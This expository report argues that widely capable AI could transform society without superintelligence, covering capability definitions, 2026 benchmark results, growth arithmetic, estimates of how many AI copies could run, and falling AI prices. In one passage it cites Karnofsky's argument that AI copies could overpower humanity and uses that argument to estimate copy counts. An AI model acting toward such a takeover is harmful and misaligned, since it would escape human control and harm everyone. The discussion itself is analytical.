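# Why widely capable AI could transform society without being superintelligent

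## Widely capable AI, superintelligence and the argument in outline

Widely capable AI is AI that can do a large share of the tasks people do for pay, across many fields, about as well as a competent human. Some researchers argue that such systems could change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, even if no machine ever far surpasses the best human minds. The idea predates the current generation of AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described scholars adopting the term "transformative AI" to include systems that might remake society without human-level abilities.

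If widely capable AI is enough to cause upheaval, then doubts about superintelligence, a machine far better than any person at nearly everything, are not enough reason to expect calm. This matters because much of the public debate over AI concerns superintelligence, and many people who think it impossible or very distant conclude that AI will amount to a handy office tool. They would need a separate reason for that conclusion, such as that AI will stay too unreliable or that employers will adopt it too slowly to disrupt much.

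Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI*, a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, that even on a pessimistic view of further breakthroughs, falling prices would turn the mental work AI can already do into a commodity. They compare the consequences for jobs, education and politics to those of mechanical industrialisation. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible. They also allow that human-level AI might be no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone.

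### Three levels of ability, and an accountant

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all or nearly all the economically valuable work that humans do. Other definitions are less demanding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, requires only "most" such work, at or above human level. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work. Both definitions are close to this report's definition of widely capable AI.

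Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields of thought. This wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, it sets by far the highest of the commonly used thresholds for AI capability. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly, as AI that would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would do so perhaps ten times faster.

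The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap comes from the difference between what machines can do and what employers have handed over to them.

The levels are easier to compare using an example, such as an accountant's job. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States employed close to 1.6 million accountants in 2024. At the end of each month, an accountant checks the bank statement against the ledger and explains the differences, posts invoices, compares spending with the budget, and records costs the company has incurred but not yet paid. Beyond this core work, she chases a supplier for a missing document, walks through the warehouse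 to count stock, tells the owner that the firm cannot afford another van, and answers for the accounts if they are wrong.

A widely capable system would do a company's accounts about as well as a competent accountant. It would also draft a lease, repair the payroll software and translate the owner's letters, but it might still be useless in the warehouse or with a nervous client. AGI would also do that work, and the work of almost every other occupation, to an ordinary professional standard, so the company would need people for hardly any task. Neither system has to be a better accountant than the best partner at a large auditing firm, but a superintelligence would be. It might find in an afternoon a fraud that every investigator in the country had missed for years, and it would be equally far ahead in biology, law and military strategy.

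Real systems do not advance evenly across tasks. AISafety.info expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks well before it reaches human level at all of them, and Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many. A system with expert ability in every field and better-than-expert ability in none would be unlike any human. Genewein and colleagues are inclined to count it as a form of superintelligence, but under the definitions used here it is AGI, because it does not greatly exceed the best humans in any field. Readers who agree with them will think the argument assumes somewhat more capable AI than "without superintelligence" suggests.

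A fourth term, transformative AI, is defined by its effect on society rather than by any level of skill. Our World in Data, a research publication, makes the same distinction between human-level AI and transformative AI.

### Four premises

The argument from widely capable AI to deep social change has four premises.

1. AI can do most of the tasks that people do at a computer, at a cost that competes with human wages.
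2. Its operators can copy it and run it in great numbers.
3. Firms and states have strong reasons to use it.
4. Present institutions rest on human work being scarce and needed.

If all four premises hold, a cheap substitute for a great deal of human work will arrive in quantity, and organisations will adopt it because their rivals will. Meanwhile, the arrangements that depend on labour being scarce will weaken: wages as the main income of most households, taxes on those wages, and the leverage of workers who can walk out. None of the premises assumes a mind better than the best human one. Each is open to doubt, and the sections below test each in turn.

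The first premise makes claims about both ability and price, and the claim about price has good support so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to a quarter or less each year. At that pace, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. The market price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, depending on the estimate. These are extrapolations from short runs of data, and Genewein and colleagues note that they could mislead if the most useful work keeps requiring the newest and largest models, which cost more to run.

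The second premise applies to software but not to people. A firm that has trained one good accountant must start again with the next, but it can copy a good program exactly, including its accumulated experience, for as long as it can pay for the computing capacity.

The third premise rests on competition. An accounting practice that pays a few dollars for AI to do work that costs its rival a day's wages can undercut that rival. Competition between states is harsher. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI pushes both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. Even when the reasons to adopt AI are strong, though, liability rules, professional licences and habit can hold adoption back.

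The fourth premise is the least technical, and the argument probably depends on it most. Governments depend on wage-earners for revenue, schools prepare children for jobs, and a strike works only because an employer needs the strikers. How much of this would break down and how much would adapt depends more on politics than on technology.

Even if we accept every premise, the premises give the direction of the change but not its size. A society that loses something it depended on might adjust a little, or it might have to rebuild itself. The economic models in later sections are largely attempts to estimate how large the change would be.

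### What AI can do in December 2026

The best AI systems now match or beat specialists on well-defined intellectual problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write and run code, got 49 right at an average cost below three dollars each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. In software, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the average task cost $6.72 at a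 slightly lower effort setting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours.

The same systems are much weaker when nobody has defined the problem for them. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that AI agents are poor at choosing which questions are worth answering and at switching to an easier question when the first proves too hard. Cognition reports a similar problem in programming, where its engineers still have to step in because models misjudge what the user wants, break unwritten constraints, and fail to foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

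GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 14.0 percent of the 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics in *OpenProblemBench* (2026). This is far below the earlier score of 49 out of 50, but a competent human would solve almost none of these problems. The result shows a limit on AI's ability to make discoveries, and has little bearing on whether AI can do ordinary paid work.

AI's more telling failures are in ordinary paid work. AI passed the accountants' professional examinations in 2023, yet in July 2026 the best model that Benchek and colleagues tested met only 56.4 percent of the criteria on realistic bookkeeping tasks. Practitioners with a median of 11 years' experience had written the tasks around ten invented companies. The models were even weaker on consistency, and none got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Newer models have since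 replaced those models, but results for auditing were similar in September. The agents in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) completed large parts of an audit file considerably faster than auditors do, but they did not reliably produce work that could go out unreviewed.

Surprisingly, AI did better on quantum gravity problems than on a month-end close. This is probably because the physics problems were complete and each had a single checkable answer, whereas the bookkeeping tasks required a model to find and reconcile seven or eight files and work out, without being told, what a competent accountant would do. Most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined were reasoning errors, so better software around the model would not have prevented many of them.

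AI is similarly uneven at freelance work, which covers a wider range of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a project as automated only when human judges rate the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. By July 2026 the best system had automated 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent less than a year before. The time a job takes a human did not predict whether AI could do it. Models finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

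These results show that the AI of late 2026 falls short of the first premise, because it cannot yet do most computer work to a professional standard without supervision. But the freelance figure rose sixfold in under a year, so its current level is a poor basis for lasting scepticism.

### Economic terms

Claims about the size of the effect use economic terms. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. If a farmer sells wheat for 40 to a baker, who sells the bread made from it for 100, GDP rises by 100, not 140, because the price of the bread already includes the wheat. The growth rate is the yearly percentage change in GDP after adjusting for inflation. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate become large over time. An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and one that grows 30 percent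 a year doubles in less than three.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. If AI lets an accountant close the books of six companies a week instead of four, in the same hours, her labour productivity rises by half. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. If a firm reorganises its work and gets 5 percent more output from the same staff and capital, its TFP rises by 5 percent.

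The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. If a firm generates 100 in income and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60 percent. If AI doubles the firm's income and the wage bill stays at 60, the share falls to 30 percent, even though nobody has taken a pay cut.

Many economists study automation with a task model. They treat output as the result of many separate tasks and assign each one to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. In an accounting office, the tasks might be entering data, preparing accounts and reviewing them. Automation then means that a task moves from people to machines. This need not eliminate any job, because most jobs include some tasks that machines do more cheaply and some that people do.

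A task model's predictions depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it measures how far the mix of tasks shifts when their relative price changes. If reviewing becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to preparing, and offices respond by doing 0.5 percent less reviewing relative to preparing, the elasticity is 0.5. Every task is essential when the elasticity is below one.

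Suppose that preparing and reviewing count equally, and that AI multiplies the amount of preparing by 100 while the amount of reviewing stays the same. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 2 makes the office's output rise about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 1, output is the geometric mean of the two tasks, √(100 × 1), so it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/100 + 1), so it rises to about 1.98 times its original level, and it would stay below double however much more preparing AI did.

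## What makes an effect on society transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explains how the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) thought about AI as a cause to fund. Karnofsky judged causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, so he looked for the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them. He chose the agricultural revolution, in which hunter-gatherers became settled farmers, and the Industrial Revolution. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to one of these.

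### Why the definition rests on effect

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effect on society, whereas definitions of AGI and superintelligence specify a level of skill. His definition includes AI systems that might change the world through a handful of abilities while lacking most of the others that people have. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. If it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, it would be transformative even if it could not do other jobs, such as running a restaurant. Defining transformative AI by its effect also avoids disputes that don't affect the size of the impact, such as whether a machine could be conscious.

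Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that definitions based on ability have another weakness, because the tasks people do change as machines take over some and people invent others. The investor Vinod Khosla, for example, has proposed looking for AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. But machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people performed in 1800, and people still have plenty of work.

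A drawback of defining transformative AI by its effect is that nobody can tell whether a machine is transformative by inspecting it, because the effect depends on what people do with it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 and at first saw it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval war. Two people can therefore agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it will prove transformative, as happens in much of the dispute over widely capable AI.

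Karnofsky admitted that his rough definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. AI meets it by passing any one of three tests:

- a science test: AI could do, without human help, all the necessary work of the scientists who develop some new technology, and that technology then becomes the main driver of a transition on the required scale;
- a jobs test: AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
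- a test for technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, which must become the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs test is a test of ability, although it avoids the objection about shifting tasks by fixing its list at 2016. It is close to the definition of widely capable AI, so if passing it made AI transformative by definition, the claim that widely capable AI would transform society would be true whatever happened to society. Karnofsky thought that AI which passed the test would quite likely bring about a transition on the scale of his rough definition, but he said that neither definition strictly implies the other. The rough definition is therefore better to use, because the claim still has to be proved under it.

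### How large the Industrial Revolution was

Many readers underestimated the scale of change implied by the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of wellbeing and power across recorded history, and he explained the data in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017).

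Muehlhauser uses life expectancy to measure physical health, and GDP per head and the share of people in extreme poverty to measure economic wellbeing. Three more measures concern people's power to live as they wish: the energy a society captures per person, its capacity to make war, and the share of people who live in a democracy. He uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and because historians have recorded wars unusually well.

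Before the Industrial Revolution, average life expectancy probably varied by no more than about five years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Fewer than 1 percent of people lived in a democracy in 1800. The trends in these measures all changed sharply soon after that date, and no other event in recorded history changed them comparably. The Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population but had no lasting effect on them.

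The early data are thin. Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness or for the quality of social ties, and the figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also warns that the Industrial Revolution may not have caused all of these changes. The economist Brad DeLong, whose income estimates Muehlhauser used, quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who argues that human capabilities were rising before 1800 but incomes stayed flat because population grew and absorbed the gains. The bend in GDP per head is therefore partly the point at which output began to grow faster than population, and it understates how much the world was changing before then.

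A transformation could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser guesses that he would begin to worry seriously about a reversal of the Industrial Revolution if a catastrophe killed 15 percent of humanity within three decades. He calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and adds that worldwide authoritarian rule could set society back with far fewer deaths.

### Rival definitions

Other writers have used a lower threshold or a different criterion. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda on how societies should manage AI, Dafoe (2018) calls AI transformative if it could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He chose a threshold between the everyday reorganisation of industries and the revolutionary changes that Karnofsky meant. He argued that a wider term lets researchers join the broader debate about AI and keeps them alert to small beginnings, since few people would have seen a revolution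 in the first steam engines or domesticated plants. He conceded that it might distract them from the largest effects. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, written for European policymakers, follows his definition.

Dafoe's inclusion of power matters more than his lower threshold, because a change in who can command whom counts under his definition even if nobody's income changes.

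Zhang and Dafoe (2019) returned to the higher standard in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American public opinion, describing AI whose long-term impacts may be "as profound as the industrial revolution". Horowitz instead defined transformative AI by ability, placing it on a scale between programs that do one narrow task and superintelligence. By that definition, every general chatbot of 2026 is transformative, because it does many things and is not superintelligent, while a superintelligence that remade the world would not be. The scale helped Horowitz sort kinds of AI in an article about narrow military uses, but it does not measure the size of their effects.

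### Three levels of transformation

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to organize these usages in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They start by requiring that every transformative technology cause what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Change can become irreversible because people come to depend on a technology, or because the technology permanently changes what it makes sense for them to do.

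They then separate three levels.

- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly to one domain, such as warfare or education.
- Transformative AI could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society. One sign of it is a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
- Radically transformative AI could do all this and also radically change the measures of human progress and wellbeing, or reverse social trends that had seemed permanent.

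The change is broader at the middle level than at the narrow one, and more extreme at the radical level than at the middle one. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense, which corresponds to the radical level. Other writers may use the term differently. One who compares AI to electricity (the middle level) and another who compares it to the Industrial Revolution (the radical level) may both call it transformative.

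The scheme has two gaps. It sets no minimum size for a change, so a trivial one can look irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s although many people now consider it a poor layout. The scheme also has no category for a change that is extreme but narrow. They note that breadth and extremity often go together and, for practical reasons, concentrate on cases where they do.

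They think the radical level of change would probably come from AI that can perform most economically relevant tasks, either as one system or as many separate services, and that this need not involve fully human-level intelligence. They call this plausible but do not estimate how likely it is.

### Hard cases

Electricity is a standard example of the middle level. It affects almost every part of life, and hospitals and trade depend on it so heavily that abolishing it would probably kill a vast number of people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not class it as radical because it did not, on its own, change the trend in measures of wellbeing as the Industrial Revolution did. But on the figures above, GDP per head rose a little over threefold in the nineteenth century and almost tenfold in the twentieth, when electricity spread. Those figures alone cannot show that steam changed the trend and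 electricity merely continued it, because that is a claim about causes. Historians also disagree about how much the steam engine contributed. Radical change seems to have come from clusters of technologies, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be better understood as a source of such a cluster than as a single invention.

Nuclear weapons permanently changed the calculations of great powers but left most of daily life unchanged, so their effects so far place them at the lowest level, narrowly transformative. The levels refer to the *potential* for change, however, and nuclear weapons could belong at the highest level because their potential effects include a war that could kill far more than 15 percent of humanity. The definitions set no minimum probability for an effect to count as part of a technology's potential, and this gap also affects any verdict on AI.

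The internet fits the middle level fairly well. It has spread into work, politics and private life, and removing it would be nearly as hard as removing electricity. Its effect on productivity is less clear, although general-purpose technologies often bring their gains late, after firms have made many complementary inventions. Muehlhauser's curves show no second bend on the scale of the one after 1800.

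The definitions don't clearly settle whether the printing press was transformative. Printing let the written word flourish and, as Horowitz notes, prepared the way for new forms of political protest. These effects were broad and surely irreversible. Yet income per head stayed within its old range for more than three centuries after Gutenberg, so printing fails any test that relies on output. But if it helped make the Industrial Revolution possible, it might deserve some credit for the largest change in the trend of income per head. None of the definitions sets a time limit or a rule for dividing credit between a cause and its distant consequences.

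As of 2026, AI has probably reached the narrow level. The clearest candidate is programming, where the change is hard to reverse because people around the world have already downloaded capable models that nobody can recall. It is doubtful that AI has reached the middle level. It has many uses, but *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) still puts current growth at about 2 percent a year, which does not suggest a general leap in productivity. AI has not reached the radical level so far, since it has not changed the trend in any of the six curves.

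That answer has limited value as a forecast. In a footnote to its clarification, Open Philanthropy distinguishes between when an effect becomes more or less inevitable and when it becomes visible. The consequences of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, though most had not yet happened. Someone who looked only at incomes that year would have seen almost no effect. A lower level of transformation also doesn't reliably indicate that a higher one will follow. The effects of steam power grew into a radical transformation, while those of nuclear weapons have stayed narrow for eighty years.

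### From "transformative" to growth rates

Economists often want a numerical threshold for calling an effect transformative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report one proposed threshold, growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the average since industrialisation began. Thirty percent is also the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Moll and Imas think people judge growth rates badly, so they suggest first asking how much richer a society will be in 15 years and then working out the yearly rate. If income is multiplied by M over T years, the yearly rate is M^(1/T) − 1. A society must therefore grow by 4.7 percent a year to become twice as rich in 15 years, and by 16.6 percent a year to become ten times as rich.

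| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (about today's rate) | 1.3 times as high | 1.8 times as high |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

These figures assume that the new rate begins at once. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double by the same date.

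Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, since it would require five assumptions to hold at once. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, and they call even that "massive". Their article is therefore a case against explosive growth, not against transformative AI.

The Industrial Revolution transformed society without explosive growth. If GDP per head was 200 in 1800, the top of its earlier range, it grew by about 0.8 percent a year until 1850, by 1.6 percent in the second half of the century and by 2.3 percent in the twentieth century. Total output grew faster than this because the population was also growing, but still far less than 30 percent a year. A definition of transformation that required explosive growth would therefore exclude the Industrial Revolution.

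One reasonable defense of the threshold is that growth per head was close to zero before 1800, so industry multiplied the rate many times over, and the equivalent today would be a jump from about 3 percent to 30. A large rise in income is also not enough by itself, because growth has to depart from its existing path. At a steady 2 percent, income would grow about 52-fold over the next two centuries, more than the 33-fold rise between 1800 and 2000, but nobody would credit AI with a revolution if that were all that happened.

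Whether growth of 4.7 percent is a large enough change depends on how we measure it. As a ratio, a rise from 2 percent to 4.7 is small compared with what happened after 1800. In percentage points, it is slightly larger than the whole rise from near zero to the twentieth-century average, and it would take years instead of generations. Percentage points seem the better measure, because the growth rate itself determines how fast living standards change. Still, growth would have to stay at 4.7 percent for well over 15 years to match the Industrial Revolution. Fifteen years is only long enough for one doubling, and the faster growth could end there.

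### What GDP leaves out

GDP can also fail to reflect a transformation. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz on how the standard statistics fail to capture free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Suppose a free chatbot gives a woman sound medical advice that she could never have afforded from a doctor. She is better off, but because she paid nothing, her gain does not appear in GDP. If AI gave a billion people such help, welfare could rise a great deal while measured growth barely changed.

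Changes in power are even harder to see in output figures. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI surveillance, if widely used, could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, although they expect this to depend more on politics than on technology. A country could lose its political freedom this way while its economy kept growing at 2 percent a year. Dafoe's definition would count that loss as transformative. Karnofsky's might too, if the loss lasted and spread far enough to rival the earlier revolutions. It would also show up in one of Muehlhauser's six curves.

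The agricultural revolution suggests that a transformation need not make life better. It changed human life as thoroughly as anything has, and it is one of the two revolutions Karnofsky uses as a standard for judging AI. Yet on his blog, Cold Takes, he guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably as farming spread, and that more people came to live under rigid hierarchies or in slavery.

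## Why human-level software differs from a human worker

A firm that hires one more accountant gains one person's working hours, but its gain from a program that does accounts equally well depends on how many copies it can afford to run, and on how fast and how long each one works. According to the copying argument, human-level ability is therefore enough for software to have a very large effect.

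### How software multiplies ability

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers at great expense, but the developer pays for it once and can then copy the file in minutes or hours. Hardware limits how many copies can run, because each one takes up memory and processing time on a chip. The research institute Epoch AI expects chips to be scarce, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that access to the most capable models will become more expensive while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

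Copies can also work in parallel. If an office has a thousand invoices to post, a thousand copies can take one each. But some steps must wait for others. For example, nobody can close the books until the invoices are in. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence, n copies can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n). When a tenth of the job is sequential, ten copies can make it at most about 5.3 times as fast, and even a million copies cannot make it more than ten times as fast. The formula leaves out the effort of dividing the work and combining the results. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that this effort could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers.

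Each copy may work faster than a person, at least on text. People think at roughly 380 words a minute. AI models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Each agent must run at 20 or 60 tokens a second (about 900 or 2,700 words a minute).

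AI can write much faster than a person without being faster at other work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts AI's output of code and documents at 10 to 100 times a person's, but finds it no faster than people at clicking through desktop software. In one test of using such software, the best agent at the time succeeded about as often as people did (72.7 percent against 72.4), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Thinking faster also doesn't help an accountant who is waiting for a supplier to send a missing document.

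Operators can run fewer copies at higher speed, because a chip that serves fewer agents can serve each one faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That forecast concerns superintelligent AI, but the arithmetic would be the same for human-level AI. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, and they finish sequential work much sooner.

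Software also needs no sleep. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that runs without stopping works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The advantage shrinks if the agent has to wait overnight for someone to approve its work.

Finally, copies can share what they learn. An accountant who works out how a client's odd ledger works has to explain it to each colleague. A developer can collect the records of many copies at work, train a new version on them and replace every copy at once, or give all the copies a shared file of notes. Epoch AI argued in October 2025 that millions of copies learning this way could pick up missing skills very quickly. But a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a lesson does not spread until somebody collects it, checks it and trains on it. Wrong lessons also spread as easily as right ones, and clients may refuse to let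 a developer use their records.

### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky made an early estimate of how many copies of a model its developer could run, as part of an argument that AI could overpower humanity. He reasoned that training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so a developer with enough chips to train it can afterwards use the same chips to run many copies. If, for illustration, training takes 10^31 arithmetic operations and one copy needs 10^15 a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, the computation used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

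Karnofsky took his inputs from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. He assumed that around 2036 someone would build AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He concluded that its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He called this only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relies on a hypothetical training run, while later estimates start from the chips that companies own or are about to buy.

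In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its existing hardware, counting only tasks that its models could do. Epoch divided the number of tokens the models could produce in a day by the number needed to match one person's working day.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens from its computing capacity and from its usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The estimate from usage was similar. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and business customers added a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

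The number of tokens in a working day is much harder to estimate. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, eight hours of thought comes to about 240,000 tokens, and dividing by that figure gives some 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour, as timed by the evaluation group METR. A full day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

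Epoch combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is a rough guide at best. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as some earlier estimates did, gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own result, although its figures imply a gap of about 70 times. The estimate depends as much on how one defines a worker as on the number of chips.

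In later Epoch research, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated the number of AI chips in the world instead of at one company. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips could exist, in equivalents of NVIDIA's GB300. They then multiplied that number by how many agents one GB300 can serve at once.

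Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at the same time using today's most capable models. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

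Serving speed explains most of the difference between those results. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 can serve 57.5 agents at once using DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, but each of those chips could serve only one to five agents using the most capable models.

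The 2026 estimate is much higher than the 2025 one partly because it covers the whole industry and includes hardware that manufacturers haven't shipped yet. It also counts each running session as an agent, however much work the session gets done, whereas Epoch's 2025 estimate defined a digital worker by an amount of completed work. At 20 tokens a second, an agent that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did would take between 83 minutes and 14 hours to finish a task that takes a person one hour. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but an hour of an agent's time is clearly not the same as an hour of a person's.

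The total is also based on every chip running agents, although companies need many chips to train new models. For their revenue forecast, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of computing capacity serves paying customers. A fifth of the total would be about 7 to 34 million agents, working as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees. That is still comparable to the American knowledge workforce, but far smaller than the world's population.

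It is uncertain whether customers would want so many agents. At current prices, that fifth of the chips would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold annually, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore acknowledge that the build-up could produce more agents than there is work for.

### The falling price of AI performance

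A glut would push prices down, and they are already falling. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. By their comparison, AI performance is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did.

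The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks that included software engineering. They also note that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

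Investors may be subsidising these prices, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected, and some of the prices are probably too low to last. But a constant subsidy would lower a price without making it fall any faster, and subsidies could not plausibly explain a 13-fold decline each year for three years, which reduces a price by a factor of about 2,200.

Suppose a person charges $100 to reconcile a set of accounts and AI does it for $50. Saving $50 may not justify reorganising the office. But if the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, the job will cost $3.85 next year and about 30 cents the year after. Even if it falls only fivefold a year, the job will cost $10 and then $2, while the person will still need to charge about $100.

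This comparison assumes that the AI's work needs no checking. Suppose instead that a person spends $25 worth of time checking each job, and that 30 percent of the jobs are so poor that somebody has to redo them for $100 each. Redoing them adds an average of $30 to the cost of each job.

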